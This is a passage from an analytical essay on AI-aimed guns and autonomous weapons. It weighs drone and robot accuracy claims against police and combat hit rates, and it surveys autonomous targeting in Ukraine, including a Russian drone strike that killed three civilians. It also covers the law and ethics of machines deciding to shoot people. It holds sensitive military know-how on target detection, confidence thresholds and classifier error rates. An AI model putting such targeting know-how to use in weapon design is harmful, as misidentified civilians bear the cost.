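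A drone flying at 400 km/h crosses that kilometre in nine seconds, and a person would struggle to aim a machine gun well in that time. The shoot-downs show that the guns can work, but how often they work is unknown because nobody has published how many drones flew past the turrets unharmed or how many rounds each success took.

The helicopter-mounted Khyzhak has a similar gap in its record. The footage of it came from the charity that bought it. UNITED24 Media reports that the same gun can go on a ground robot, so an army that already owns a Khyzhak could test it against ground targets without buying anything new.

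Bangkok Post's *China's PLA found 'shooting at drone swarms challenging'* describes a Chinese air-defence exercise in which gunners struggled against drones. A military commentator suggested that some of the guns dated from the 1990s or 2000s. If he is right, better fire control might have made a large difference, but the exercise included no modern guns for comparison.

### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

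The best-known use of a computer-assisted gun on a person is the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, in an ambush east of Tehran in November 2020. The New York Times reported the following year that Israeli agents had killed him with a machine gun in a parked truck, and that the man who fired it was outside Iran. By its account, software corrected for the delay in the satellite link, the shaking of the gun and the movement of Fakhrizadeh's car. The gun reportedly fired 15 rounds, and his wife, who was with him, was unhurt.

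If the account is accurate, software helped an operator very far away hit a moving man without hitting the person next to him. That is better evidence about shooting at people than any of the range tests. But it is a single case, and the newspaper relied largely on intelligence officials. The attackers knew the route, prepared the position and waited for one man who wasn't expecting them. An infantry soldier rarely gets a shot like that. A human also chose the target and fired, so the case doesn't show that AI could have done either.

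| Weapon | Source of the result | Did the target move, hide or shoot back? | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rifle drone | Its developers | None of these | 20 of 20 hits at 100 m, 19 of 20 at 50 m |
| Robot dog | The team that armed it | Apparently none of these | Half of the shots within about 5 cm at 100 m |
| Smash Dragon | Its manufacturer | Some targets moved | No figures |
| Kyiv turrets | Ukrainian air force | Moved fast, but in open sky | Some drones shot down, no hit rate |
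| Khyzhak on a helicopter | The charity that bought it | Moved, in open sky | Video, no hit rate |
| Gun used in Iran in 2020 | The New York Times | Moved, with no warning of the attack | One man killed with 15 rounds |

### How often people hit in a real fight

Storr estimates that soldiers lose about 99% of their accuracy between the shooting range and a firefight, which sounds extreme. Combat data is scarce, partly because nobody records hits during a battle.

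The number of rounds fired per casualty is a very poor measure of aim, because soldiers also fire to keep people pinned down. Isegoria's *Only bullets that hit count* quotes an article that calls the ratio highly debatable and mentions figures as high as 100,000. Storr estimates that pinning down ten people for an hour could take up to 15,000 rounds, and a unit could fire all of them exactly where it meant to without hitting anybody.

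American Rifleman's *Throwback Thursday—Vietnam* is more useful because it describes shots that soldiers meant to hit an enemy. It gives an observer's estimate that American riflemen in Vietnam missed four times out of five when they met an enemy by surprise, in the open, 7 to 15 metres away. The estimate isn't based on a count, but police records also suggest a high miss rate.

Police departments have better data than armies because they investigate their shootings. In New York, officers must report any shot they fire outside a range, and the department then investigates, according to RAND's *Evaluation of the NYPD Firearm Training and Firearm-Discharge Review Process*. In *Hitting (or missing) the mark*, Donner and Popovich (2018) used similar records from Dallas to study shootings between 2003 and 2017 that involved one officer and one suspect.

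*Field Shooting Accuracy Study* reports that police officers hit the suspect at least once in 54% of 149 shootings. In the 134 shootings where the number of rounds was known, officers fired 354 rounds and 35% hit. Excluding one officer who missed 23 times raises that rate only to about 37%. Officers hit more often in daylight and when the suspect was unarmed.

Between 1998 and 2006, New York police officers hit with 30% of their rounds when the suspect didn't fire back, but with 18% in gunfights, according to PolitiFact. Within seven yards (about 6.4 metres), they hit with 37%.

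| Situation | Share of rounds that hit |
|---|---|
| Dallas, one officer and one suspect | 35% |
| New York, suspect fired back | 18% |
| New York, suspect didn't fire back | 30% |
| New York, within seven yards | 37% |
| Vietnam, surprise encounters at 7 to 15 m | About 20%, by one estimate |

Return fire seems to have reduced the New York officers' accuracy by two-fifths, far less than the tenfold loss that Storr gives for soldiers. Both figures could be right, because police gunfights mostly happen at very short range and end quickly, while a soldier under fire may be 200 metres from an enemy he can barely see and can usually choose to keep his head down. The New York comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fear, since suspects with guns may have stood further away or taken cover. Still, it is a reason to treat Storr's tenfold figure as a rough estimate for one kind of fight.

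People also seem to shoot less accurately in groups, though the group itself may not be the cause. In Los Angeles County figures reported by Police1, a news site for US police officers, the average hit rate was 51% when one officer fired, 23% when two did and 9% when more than two did. Aveni, who analysed the figures, points out that shootings with several officers were three times as likely to involve a suspect with a rifle or shotgun. They also tended to happen at longer distances and in more confusion. Infantry soldiers, too, nearly always fight in groups, often at long range and in confusion.

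More range training might not help much. RAND quotes researchers who found that American police got far more handgun training and better weapons over a century, yet hardly improved at hitting people in real shootings. Police requalification tests might be part of the reason, since most instructors in one survey described them as an administrative exercise. Simon, an Army officer, argues in *Engage, Destroy, Survive* that the US Army has to change its marksmanship training and qualification standards to prepare soldiers for real engagements. Formica and Myers (2025), also Army officers, want live-fire exercises to measure marksmanship deliberately, as they write in *Rate of Fire Against Men*.

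### Would a machine keep its accuracy?

The police figures are the strongest evidence in this section for Kokotajlo's forecast. A person seven yards away is a large target. If the Chinese drone kept the same precision at that distance, half of its shots would land within 1 cm of the aim point. The New York officers missed with 63% of their rounds. Ordinary scatter and the quality of their pistols can't explain that, so most of the misses must come from fear, which a computer doesn't have, and from hurry and sudden movement.

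A camera still has to find the target. How much of Storr's hundredfold loss is due to the shooter and how much to the target matters more than whether a drone's radius is 11 cm or 5 cm.

Suppose a soldier and a drone would each hit with 99% of their shots at 100 metres on a range. By Storr's figures, the soldier would hit with about 10% in a field exercise and 1% once the enemy shoots back. If the drone's accuracy drops as much as the soldier's in the field but no further under fire, it would hit with about 10% of its shots in combat, ten times the soldier's rate. But if its software takes too long to detect people in cover, the drone could lose far more accuracy in the field than the soldier does, and being unaffected by enemy fire won't make up for that.

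The assumption that a drone loses no accuracy under fire is probably also too generous. A drone feels no fear, but bullets can destroy it, and if its pilot or software dodges them, the gun moves with the aircraft, which throws off its aim. A ground robot behind a low wall could keep its aim under rifle fire.

The range tests also don't show how many people a gun drone hits per flight, which is the number missing from the cost comparison with exploding drones. That number depends on how often the drone finds someone to shoot at, as well as on its accuracy.

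### Soldiers can use the computer too

Smart Shooter's drone, the Smash Dragon, carries a version of the company's existing Smash fire control, which sits on top of the weapon like an ordinary sight, as Lappin and Binnie explain. The main difference on the drone is that the picture goes to a distant operator. Smash sights follow a target and show the user where to aim, so a soldier with one is using the simplest version of Kokotajlo's aimbot.

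An AI-aimed machine should therefore be compared with a soldier who has a computerized sight, not with an unaided rifleman. An army that can afford the machine can afford to put the same kind of computer on its soldiers' rifles. If the sight accounts for most of the improvement, the army should buy sights, because a rifle with a sight doesn't need a battery large enough for flight or a mechanic to reload it.

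A computer sight can correct for distance and a moving target, and it can prevent a shot when the rifle isn't lined up. That should help a soldier whose hands shake or who rushes the shot, but it can't make a frightened soldier look over a wall long enough to use it. Critics of laser sights, a simpler aid, have included some police trainers. They told RAND's researchers, or wrote elsewhere, that officers would rely on the sights too much and lose their ordinary shooting skills. RAND recommended a trial before wider use, which would be sensible for computer sights too.

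Even if a soldier with the sight hits as often as the machine, the machine can fire without anyone standing behind it, which is the advantage Kokotajlo cared about most.

### The trial nobody has published

No public test has compared a machine and a soldier on the same targets under the same conditions. A fair trial would include riflemen with ordinary sights, the same riflemen with computer-aided sights, a gun drone and a gun on a ground robot. The targets would appear briefly, at distances the shooters didn't know in advance, and some would move or stay half hidden. Armies already use lasers to simulate return fire in exercises, so the trial could also count how many drones and soldiers would have been lost.

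Besides hits per shot, the referees would need to record how long each shooter took to fire, how many targets it never noticed and how often it shot at someone it should have left alone. The last of these depends more on target recognition than on aim. Each shooter would need to fire several hundred shots, in wind and at dusk as well as in calm daylight, and someone other than the manufacturer would have to publish the misses.

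## What targeting software now does without a human

Before AI can fire a gun by itself in a tree line or a village, software has to be able to work out what the target is, which isn't necessary on a shooting range. Software already does parts of this work in Ukraine, mostly on exploding drones, and it does some parts much better than others.

To attack without help, an exploding drone has to fly to the right area (navigation), notice that something is there (detection), work out what kind of thing it is (classification), pick one thing to attack (target selection) and steer into it (terminal guidance). A gun drone needs the first four functions, but uses fire control instead of terminal guidance.

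### From take-off to impact

A drone can navigate without a pilot or a satellite signal by comparing the ground below with stored images. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said in March 2025 that autonomous navigation was already in use at the front. In May 2025 Ukraine announced a "mothership" drone that could reportedly carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described the mothership's real effectiveness and autonomy as unclear.

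Software that detects and classifies targets mostly helps people who are watching video. Ukraine's Vezha system gathers video from the battlefield, and an AI system called Avengers picks out possible targets for strike units. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, by 2023 Russian software identified weapons by type in reconnaissance images and listed their coordinates, and people decided what to attack.

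Doing this on a small drone in flight is harder. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away. At that distance, targets cover very few pixels. If a wide-angle camera has a 90-degree field of view and its image is 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers about a metre at 500 metres. A truck is then seven pixels long, and a standing soldier is two pixels high and less than one pixel wide. Even at 50 metres, the soldier is only about 18 pixels high.

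Public evidence suggests that target selection without a human is still being tested. In May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in groups of two to six, that found, classified and selected targets with nobody approving the strike. This was a small test compared with the thousands of FPV drones that pilots flew each day. Frontliner reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a drone with these abilities, the V2U, near Pokrovsk in October 2025. It also mentions a newer Russian drone, the Geran-4, that supposedly detects and strikes targets on its own, but gives no evidence of how well it does so. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) cites Fedorov, the former defence minister, as saying that Ukraine is running its own trials in occupied Crimea.

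Terminal guidance is the most widely used of these functions. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software stores the image inside the mark, looks for the best match in each new frame and steers towards it. It doesn't need to identify the object. In footage from January 2024, however, a Russian loitering munition called the Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The manufacturer who complained about FPV cameras had been testing drones with terminal guidance for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". It worked fairly well on fixed-wing drones but had trouble following moving targets.

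| Function | In regular use by late 2026 | On trial or only claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Some drones match the ground to stored images | Claimed: mothership missions of up to 300 km |
| Detection | Software flags possible targets in video for people to check | On trial: drones that search by themselves |
| Classification | Software sorts vehicles and weapons into types, and people check | On trial: drones trained to recognise fixed objects such as propane tanks |
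| Target selection | No case on public record | On trial: Russian drones in Ukraine, Ukrainian drones in Crimea. Claimed: the Geran-4 |
| Terminal guidance | FPV drones and larger fixed-wing drones | Claimed: success rates of 70 to 80% across a whole force |

### A year of rapid change

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. Both armies had found it quicker to attach fibre-optic cables to their drones than to perfect the software. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* described battlefield AI as largely experimental, with people still doing most of the work.

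That judgement was out of date within a year for terminal guidance. By January 2026, both armies were fielding drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack without a human, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). From the spring, Ukraine's larger AI-guided drones were hitting supply convoys in a zone stretching about 150 miles behind the front. Axe reports that Ukrainian industry makes tens of thousands of these drones a year. Even so, in Forbes' *Ukrainian AI Drones Are Tearing Into Russian Logistics*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War credited Ukraine with only "a marginal upper hand" in drone technology and innovation.

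None of this required a drone to choose its own target. Axe calls the drones autonomous, but the software he describes takes over when an operator loses contact. The attacks on convoys are good evidence that an army can adopt steering software very quickly once it works, but much weaker evidence of how soon software will pick out people to shoot. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelensky's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. The best public evidence supporting that warning comes from a petrol station.

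### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russia attacked the city of Zaporizhzhia with Molniya drones, mass-produced aircraft that look like model aeroplanes. Human operators had programmed one of them to fly to a particular petrol station. According to experts and Ukrainian officials interviewed for The New York Times, once the drone was close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

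The drone did not reach the tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives their names.

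A Ukrainian forensic team examined the wreckage of this drone and others that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and air defence officials said that the group of about six flying that day sent no radio signals. The drones contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the US company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. In the modules' unencrypted data, investigators said they found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack.

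Outsiders have confirmed only part of this.

| Finding | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Some Molniya drones carried Nvidia computers | Reporters photographed the modules in two drones that hadn't exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were |
| The drone that killed three people carried one | Ukrainian investigators |
| The drones sent no radio signals | Ukrainian air defence officials |
| The code listed propane tanks among the targets | Ukrainian investigators |
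| The drone picked its own target | Ukrainian officials and drone experts, who infer it from the other findings |

Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. The parts that reporters did see can't settle whether the drone chose its own target. Without an antenna, nobody could have steered it by radio, but it might still have been flying to a point that a person had chosen on a map, with the computer handling only the navigation. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code is better proof that this drone chose its own target, but apparently only Ukrainians have examined it.

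The account is still probably right. Investigators had found similar wreckage before the attack, and the reporters saw two matching drones. Ukraine also openly says it is testing such systems, which makes it less likely that it invented the story to make Russia look uniquely reckless.

Bondar described the strike as the first documented case in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killed civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, makes the broader claim that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's claim is safer because Russia had been launching dozens of apparently autonomous drones a day in 2025, and if one had killed a soldier in a trench, probably nobody would have known what guided it.

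The strike is weak evidence about how well the software recognises targets, because the drone crashed on the way and may or may not have identified the propane tanks. The three people died because the drone flew badly and somebody had sent it to a petrol station in a city, not because the software mistook them for tanks. Local officials say that Russia has aimed these test drones at pumps, tanks and military recruitment centres. A propane tank is about as easy to recognise as a target can be, since it has a standard shape and never moves.

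### How software turns a picture into a label

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A recognition model is a long series of calculations on those numbers, with millions of adjustable settings. Developers train it on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. Whenever the model's answer differs from the label, the training process changes the settings slightly. After many thousands of images, the early calculations respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the later ones to combinations such as a turret on a hull.

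One widely used family of models, YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), uses a single network to produce both the boxes and a probability for each class, as Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, explain. Models calculate these probabilities in different ways. A common one turns the raw score s for each class into a share of the total:

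confidence in a class = e^s ÷ (sum of e^s over all classes)

Suppose a model has only three labels, "soldier", "vehicle" and "background", and gives an object in a field raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for them. Raising e to each score gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the model's confidence that the object is a soldier is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) ≈ 94%.

That 94% is only relative to the classes the developers supplied. It doesn't mean the model is right 94% of the time. If there is no class for civilians, a farmer with a hoe may score 94% as a soldier because that is the closest class. For example, *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) describes a small YOLO model trained on 1,700 drone images with seven classes, including soldiers, tanks and artillery, but none for civilians. Even a perfect result wouldn't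 show that the model could tell a soldier from a farmer.

Someone also has to set a threshold, the confidence at which the software reports a target. Lowering it catches more real targets but also causes more false alarms. Researchers measure the result by precision, the share of reported targets that are real, and recall, the share of real targets that the software reports. On black-and-white images, Shuvo and colleagues measured a precision of 73% and a recall of 67%, so about a quarter of the detections were wrong and the model missed a third of the objects. On images with a little added blur and haze, precision was 62% and recall was 56%.

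### Right 95% of the time, wrong about most people

Assume a much better classifier, one that correctly labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. A drone with this software flies over a town where 1,000 people are outdoors, 20 of them fighters. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters. It also flags 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. The share of flagged people who are fighters is therefore

19 ÷ (19 + 49) ≈ 28%

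and 72% of the people it flags are civilians. The software hasn't malfunctioned. Civilians simply outnumber fighters so heavily that a small share of them is a bigger group than nearly all of the fighters. With this classifier, most flagged people will be civilians wherever fighters make up less than 5% of the people in view.

In a stretch of trenches where 90 of every 100 people are enemy fighters, the same software would flag about 86 fighters and, on average, 0.5 civilians. So an accuracy figure means very little unless you know where the weapon will be used. Moving the weapon from the trenches to the town raises the share of its flags that are wrong from under 1% to 72%, even with the same software.

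Raising the threshold helps. The table below assumes that the scores of fighters and civilians follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 95% above. Each row moves the threshold by one standard deviation.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged, out of 20 | Civilians flagged, out of 980 | Share of flagged people who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 254 | 93% |
| Middle | 19 | 49 | 72% |
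| High | 15 | 4 | 21% |
| Very high | 7 | 0.1 | 2% |

At the highest threshold, the software rarely flags a civilian but misses 13 of the 20 fighters. An army might accept that in a weapon that can wait all day, but less readily in a gun meant to protect soldiers from those 13.

Real errors would probably be worse than the bell curves imply, because they aren't random. If the software mistakes a spade for a rifle, it may do so with high confidence, and then raising the threshold won't remove the mistake. Requiring two flags in a row might not help either, because the man will still be holding the spade in the next frame and the software may misread it again. If each look were independent, that rule would cut the number of civilians wrongly flagged from 49 to about two.

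Firing at the first flag would be even worse. If each look had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a civilian, about half of all civilians would be flagged at least once in 14 looks, which a camera takes in under a second.

Finding such patterns of error before a weapon goes into service is slow because people still have to go through misclassified images by hand, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at the Dutch research institute TNO, tried using a model that handles both images and text to sort the errors into groups and describe each one. The model found errors they had deliberately planted in a set of non-military images. On military images, it grouped pictures by their surroundings, but its descriptions of the groups overlapped.

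### Trucks, soldiers and the wounded

A tank is large and rigid, and few civilian objects look like one. Its engine, exhaust and tracks give off heat that shows up at night, although special coatings can weaken that heat signature, according to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026). A person is much smaller, bends into many shapes and can lie in a ditch with only a shoulder showing.

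Tests on civilian drone images show fairly clearly that software detects cars more easily than people, who are smaller. In *A text-guided vision model for enhanced recognition of small instances* (2026), the software found 74% of cars but only 31% of pedestrians, a label that covers people who are standing or walking. It found 21% of people in other postures. Soldiers spend much of their time lying down, so that result is discouraging for detecting them. But the software also found only 23% of trucks, so vehicles aren't always easier to detect than people. The test images contained 14,064 cars and 750 trucks, and if the training images had a similar mix, the model had far more examples of cars to learn from. *Attention from Above* (2026) attributes its own weakest results to classes that are both small and scarce in the data.

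A weapon may also have to find its target again after the target has gone behind a building. *VisDrone-ReID* (2026) tested how well four models could match an image of an object to other images of the same object. The best model's top match was correct for 97% of cars and 88% of pedestrians. In the other 12% of pedestrian cases, a weapon would follow the wrong person.

| Task | Result for vehicles | Result for people |
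|---|---|---|
| Find objects in civilian drone images | 74% of cars, 23% of trucks | 31% if standing or walking, 21% in other postures |
| Recognise the same object in another image | 97% of cars, 99% of buses | 88% of pedestrians |

Liezenga and colleagues, from TNO and several European defence firms and institutes, tested freely available models on 3,316 frames of military footage from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. No model scored above 10% on objects seen from the air that were less than about 32 pixels across. The soldier 50 metres from the wide-angle camera would be that small.

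People close enough to fill about 96 pixels or more were the easiest thing to detect, and the only one on which any model scored over 60%. Strict marking may partly explain the low scores, because a model lost points if it found a tank but left the barrel out of the box it drew. Nobody had trained the models on military images either, and the researchers concluded that such training was still essential. Ukraine has years of combat video to train on, so its software may well do better.

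These tests don't measure whether software can tell a fighter from a civilian, which matters more for a gun. Their only class for people is "person", or something close to it, and Liezenga and colleagues accept that a human would still have to assess the threat. Even sorting ordinary vehicles is unreliable. In *UAVD-Mamba* (2025), a standard YOLO model scored 96% on cars and 95% on buses but only 56% on vans and 54% on freight vehicles. An army that wants to spare civilian vans would need much better software. Fighters are harder to identify than vans, which have a fixed shape, because whether a man is a fighter may depend on what is under his jacket or what he was doing an hour ago.

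A soldier who is no longer a lawful target because he is wounded may still be wearing the same uniform and holding the same rifle. The nearest thing to a measured result on whether software can recognise the change comes from a project meant to save lives. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) used a drone to film healthy cadets acting out six behaviours: four signs of injury, such as limping or collapsing, plus crawling and running. The software identified the behaviour correctly 85.7% of the time.

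An error rate of 14.3% is good for helping a medic decide whom to reach first, but it would be dangerous for deciding whom to shoot. The cadets wore sensors that measured their heart rate and breathing, which an enemy won't be wearing. The researchers also used hospital records to adjust some of the readings, because healthy cadets don't have the pulse of someone who is bleeding. And the system treats crawling as a sign that someone is uninjured, although a man with a broken leg may have no other way to move. Some of the errors, however, may have been harmless confusions between one injury and another.

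Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for surrender. A soldier might raise his hands, drop his rifle, wave a cloth or walk slowly towards the drone, and terror might make him do it badly. Developers have few images of this to train on, and an enemy who knows which gesture stops the gun can fake it. A person watching through the camera, as with NC13's robots, can recognise an odd or clumsy attempt to surrender. The law requires that surrender be accepted, but software can't help anyone meet that duty unless it can recognise the attempt.

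### What this means for a gun

An exploding drone gets a better picture as it approaches. If what looked like a soldier at 200 metres turns out to be a scarecrow at 20, the pilot or the software can still turn the drone away. With a gun, the target has to be identified from the firing position. In the wide-angle camera described above, a soldier 100 metres away is about nine pixels high. A lens that magnifies ten times would make him 90 pixels high, but it would show a strip only 20 metres wide, so the gun would need a second camera to find where to point it. A ground robot can easily carry both. On a small aircraft, the extra weight leaves less for ammunition and battery, and Thor's sniper drone would have to recognise its targets from a kilometre away during a half-second stop.

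Kokotajlo's gun behind the wall would have a harder task in one respect, because it would have to fire the moment a face appears. Waiting for a few more frames would raise its confidence but give the person time to duck. With a low confidence threshold, the gun would pin down anyone who looked round the corner, including a child or a lost soldier from its own side. Friendly soldiers are a problem even where there are no civilians. When a dozen fighters are spread over 10 kilometres of front and enemy infiltrators are moving between them, a detector that labels everyone only as "person" can't safely guard the gaps.

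These difficulties would matter much less for a gun that shoots only at things that are easy to tell apart from people. Few harmless things could be mistaken for a jet-powered drone over Kyiv at night, and not many more for an armoured vehicle on a road behind enemy lines. The difficulties also matter less if a soldier picks the target and the software only follows it and times the shot. A computer sight or a remotely operated machine gun needs only the ability to follow a marked target, which spread through Ukraine's drone force within about a year.

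## Whether a machine should decide to shoot a person

A gun drone that always hit whoever it aimed at would save some lives, because protecting bystanders depends partly on hitting a fighter without hitting the people around him (Heller, 2025, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*). Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, would let machines decide whether to shoot wherever they proved at least as good at that decision as soldiers, but others would forbid it even then.

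### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, binds anyone who plans or carries out an attack, whatever the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, applies the law's main duties to autonomous weapons.

An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and may attack only the fighters. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. Whether a civilian is a lawful target can depend on his reasons, even when his actions would look the same on camera. According to the ICRC, someone who steals rifles from an army base to sell them remains protected, but someone who steals them for the enemy is a lawful target while he is doing it.

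Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula exists for comparing the two. The attacker must also do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, warn them if circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. Nobody may attack a person who is surrendering, unconscious, or too badly wounded to defend himself.

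A soldier with a rifle can check these things as he fires, but nobody can do that with an autonomous weapon. The ICRC therefore regards the attack as starting when someone switches the weapon on. That person has to be satisfied beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.

This may be possible for a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for warships. It is harder on land, even with vehicles. Scientific American reports that in 2007 the British military hastily redesigned its Brimstone missile for Afghanistan because it feared the missile might mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a truckload of insurgents. It is harder still with people, since a soldier who is a lawful target when the drone takes off may be lying unconscious, and no longer be a lawful target, when the drone finds him.

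The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The 1997 landmine treaty is a precedent, since it banned mines that people set off but not mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

### Judgement, blame and dignity

The ICRC's main reason is that these duties require judgement in context. No single gesture means surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier putting down his rifle to raise his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded man may gesture wildly in pain, or move towards the enemy because he wants a doctor.

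Heller replies that the law mostly relies on what people can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and one who secretly wants to surrender isn't protected until he shows it. The rules have to be this simple, or soldiers couldn't follow them under fire. Recognising a surrender therefore mostly means recognising objects and postures, which software may eventually do better than a frightened person. Heller admits that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. He also accepts that machines may take decades to match soldiers in close fighting in a city, if they ever do.

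Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that this optimism rests partly on sales material. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argued that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who has never existed. His evidence that machines would be good at telling real guns from fake ones included a figure of nearly 95% from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic add that software struggles to recognise violence on video, because people perform the same action in many ways and different actions can look alike.

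Heller is optimistic about autonomous weapons, but he would let a state use one only where the weapon follows the law at least as well as human soldiers do, and the state would have to prove that it does. Without a published test of surrender recognition, it is hard to see how any state could prove this today for a gun that shoots people. Heller's claim is about the future, and he accepts that it could turn out to be false.

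Critics also ask who would answer for a wrongful killing. A court can imprison a soldier who murders a prisoner, but Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that if an autonomous weapon killed the prisoner, there might be nobody a court could fairly convict. Punishing the machine would be pointless. A commander is responsible for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them, but he may have been unable to foresee what the software would do. In August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the UN and the ICRC, called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" and warned that accountability could become "increasingly elusive".

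The ICRC considers switching on a weapon without being able to predict what it will attack equivalent to firing blind, which is unlawful in itself. Unpredictability would then be a reason to blame the commander instead of an excuse for him. Prosecutors might still fail to prove what he knew, and a well-tested weapon might make a rare mistake that was nobody's fault, though a careful soldier can also make one. The difficulty of assigning blame seems a good argument for naming a responsible person before each use, but a weaker one for a ban.

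The objection about dignity would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. Human Rights Watch holds that whoever decides to end a life must understand what a life is worth, and that software reduces people to data points. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) calls this "digital dehumanisation". Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if machines come to target better than humans and could save many lives.

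Much of war already fails this standard. Artillery crews kill people they never see, and soldiers may legally shoot a stranger because of his uniform, which is also a form of classification. Schwarz and Renic reply that even a soldier who fires without knowing who is in the area understands what it means to kill and can take responsibility for it. This is a real difference between a soldier and a machine, but it probably matters little to the people who are hit.

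Heller replies that if machines killed fewer civilians, refusing to use them would lead to more deaths. Whether dignity outweighs preventing those deaths depends on whether how people are killed can matter more than how many are killed, and no weapons trial can settle that. The dignity objection looks weakest where the extra deaths would be civilian ones, because most civilians would presumably rather survive than have a human decide to kill them.

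### A machine that can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from how badly people behave in war. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted hitting or kicking civilians or damaging property when they didn't need to, and those who were angry were about twice as likely to do so. About 17% thought they should treat all civilians as insurgents. Fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, which weakens the argument that a human decision provides dignity. The survey didn't measure unlawful shootings, so it can't show how often soldiers shoot the wrong person.

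His main argument concerns self-defence. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, while a robot has no need to protect itself, so Arkin (2015) expects it to be able to hold fire when it is uncertain about a target. A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Let p be the probability that a man is about to attack, W the harm of shooting him if he is innocent, and L the harm of waiting if he does attack. Shooting does less expected harm than waiting only if

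p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + L)

If a soldier values his own life as much as the stranger's and expects to die if he waits, L equals W and he fires once p passes 50%. A drone with no friendly soldiers nearby risks only an aircraft. If losing the aircraft counts for a hundredth as much as killing an innocent man, the drone should hold fire until p passes 99%. The law doesn't reduce to this calculation, but the calculation shows how much a soldier's own danger can lower the certainty he needs before firing.

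This doesn't require software to make the decision, because a pilot several kilometres away isn't risking his life either and has the same reason to wait. But Arkin also warns that distance encourages "numbed killing", in which operators lose the sense that they are killing people, and he notes documented abuses of remotely flown aircraft. The children's accounts from Gaza, if accurate, are an example.

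But using a machine doesn't remove this problem, because somebody has to choose its threshold. An army that cares little about civilians can set W low. If the drone is protecting soldiers, L includes their lives again. The software also has to estimate p correctly. If it confidently mistook a spade for a weapon, it could shoot even with a high threshold.

In 2015 Arkin wanted a moratorium on such weapons until researchers had established whether they could reduce civilian deaths. After that he would allow them only on narrow missions, alongside soldiers, in wars between states, in places where they would meet few civilians, and with a way for people to override them. These limits resemble the ICRC's position, except that he would let the machines target people. He suggested clearing rooms as one of the missions, which seems a poor choice because civilians also shelter in rooms.

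### How much soldiers deliberate

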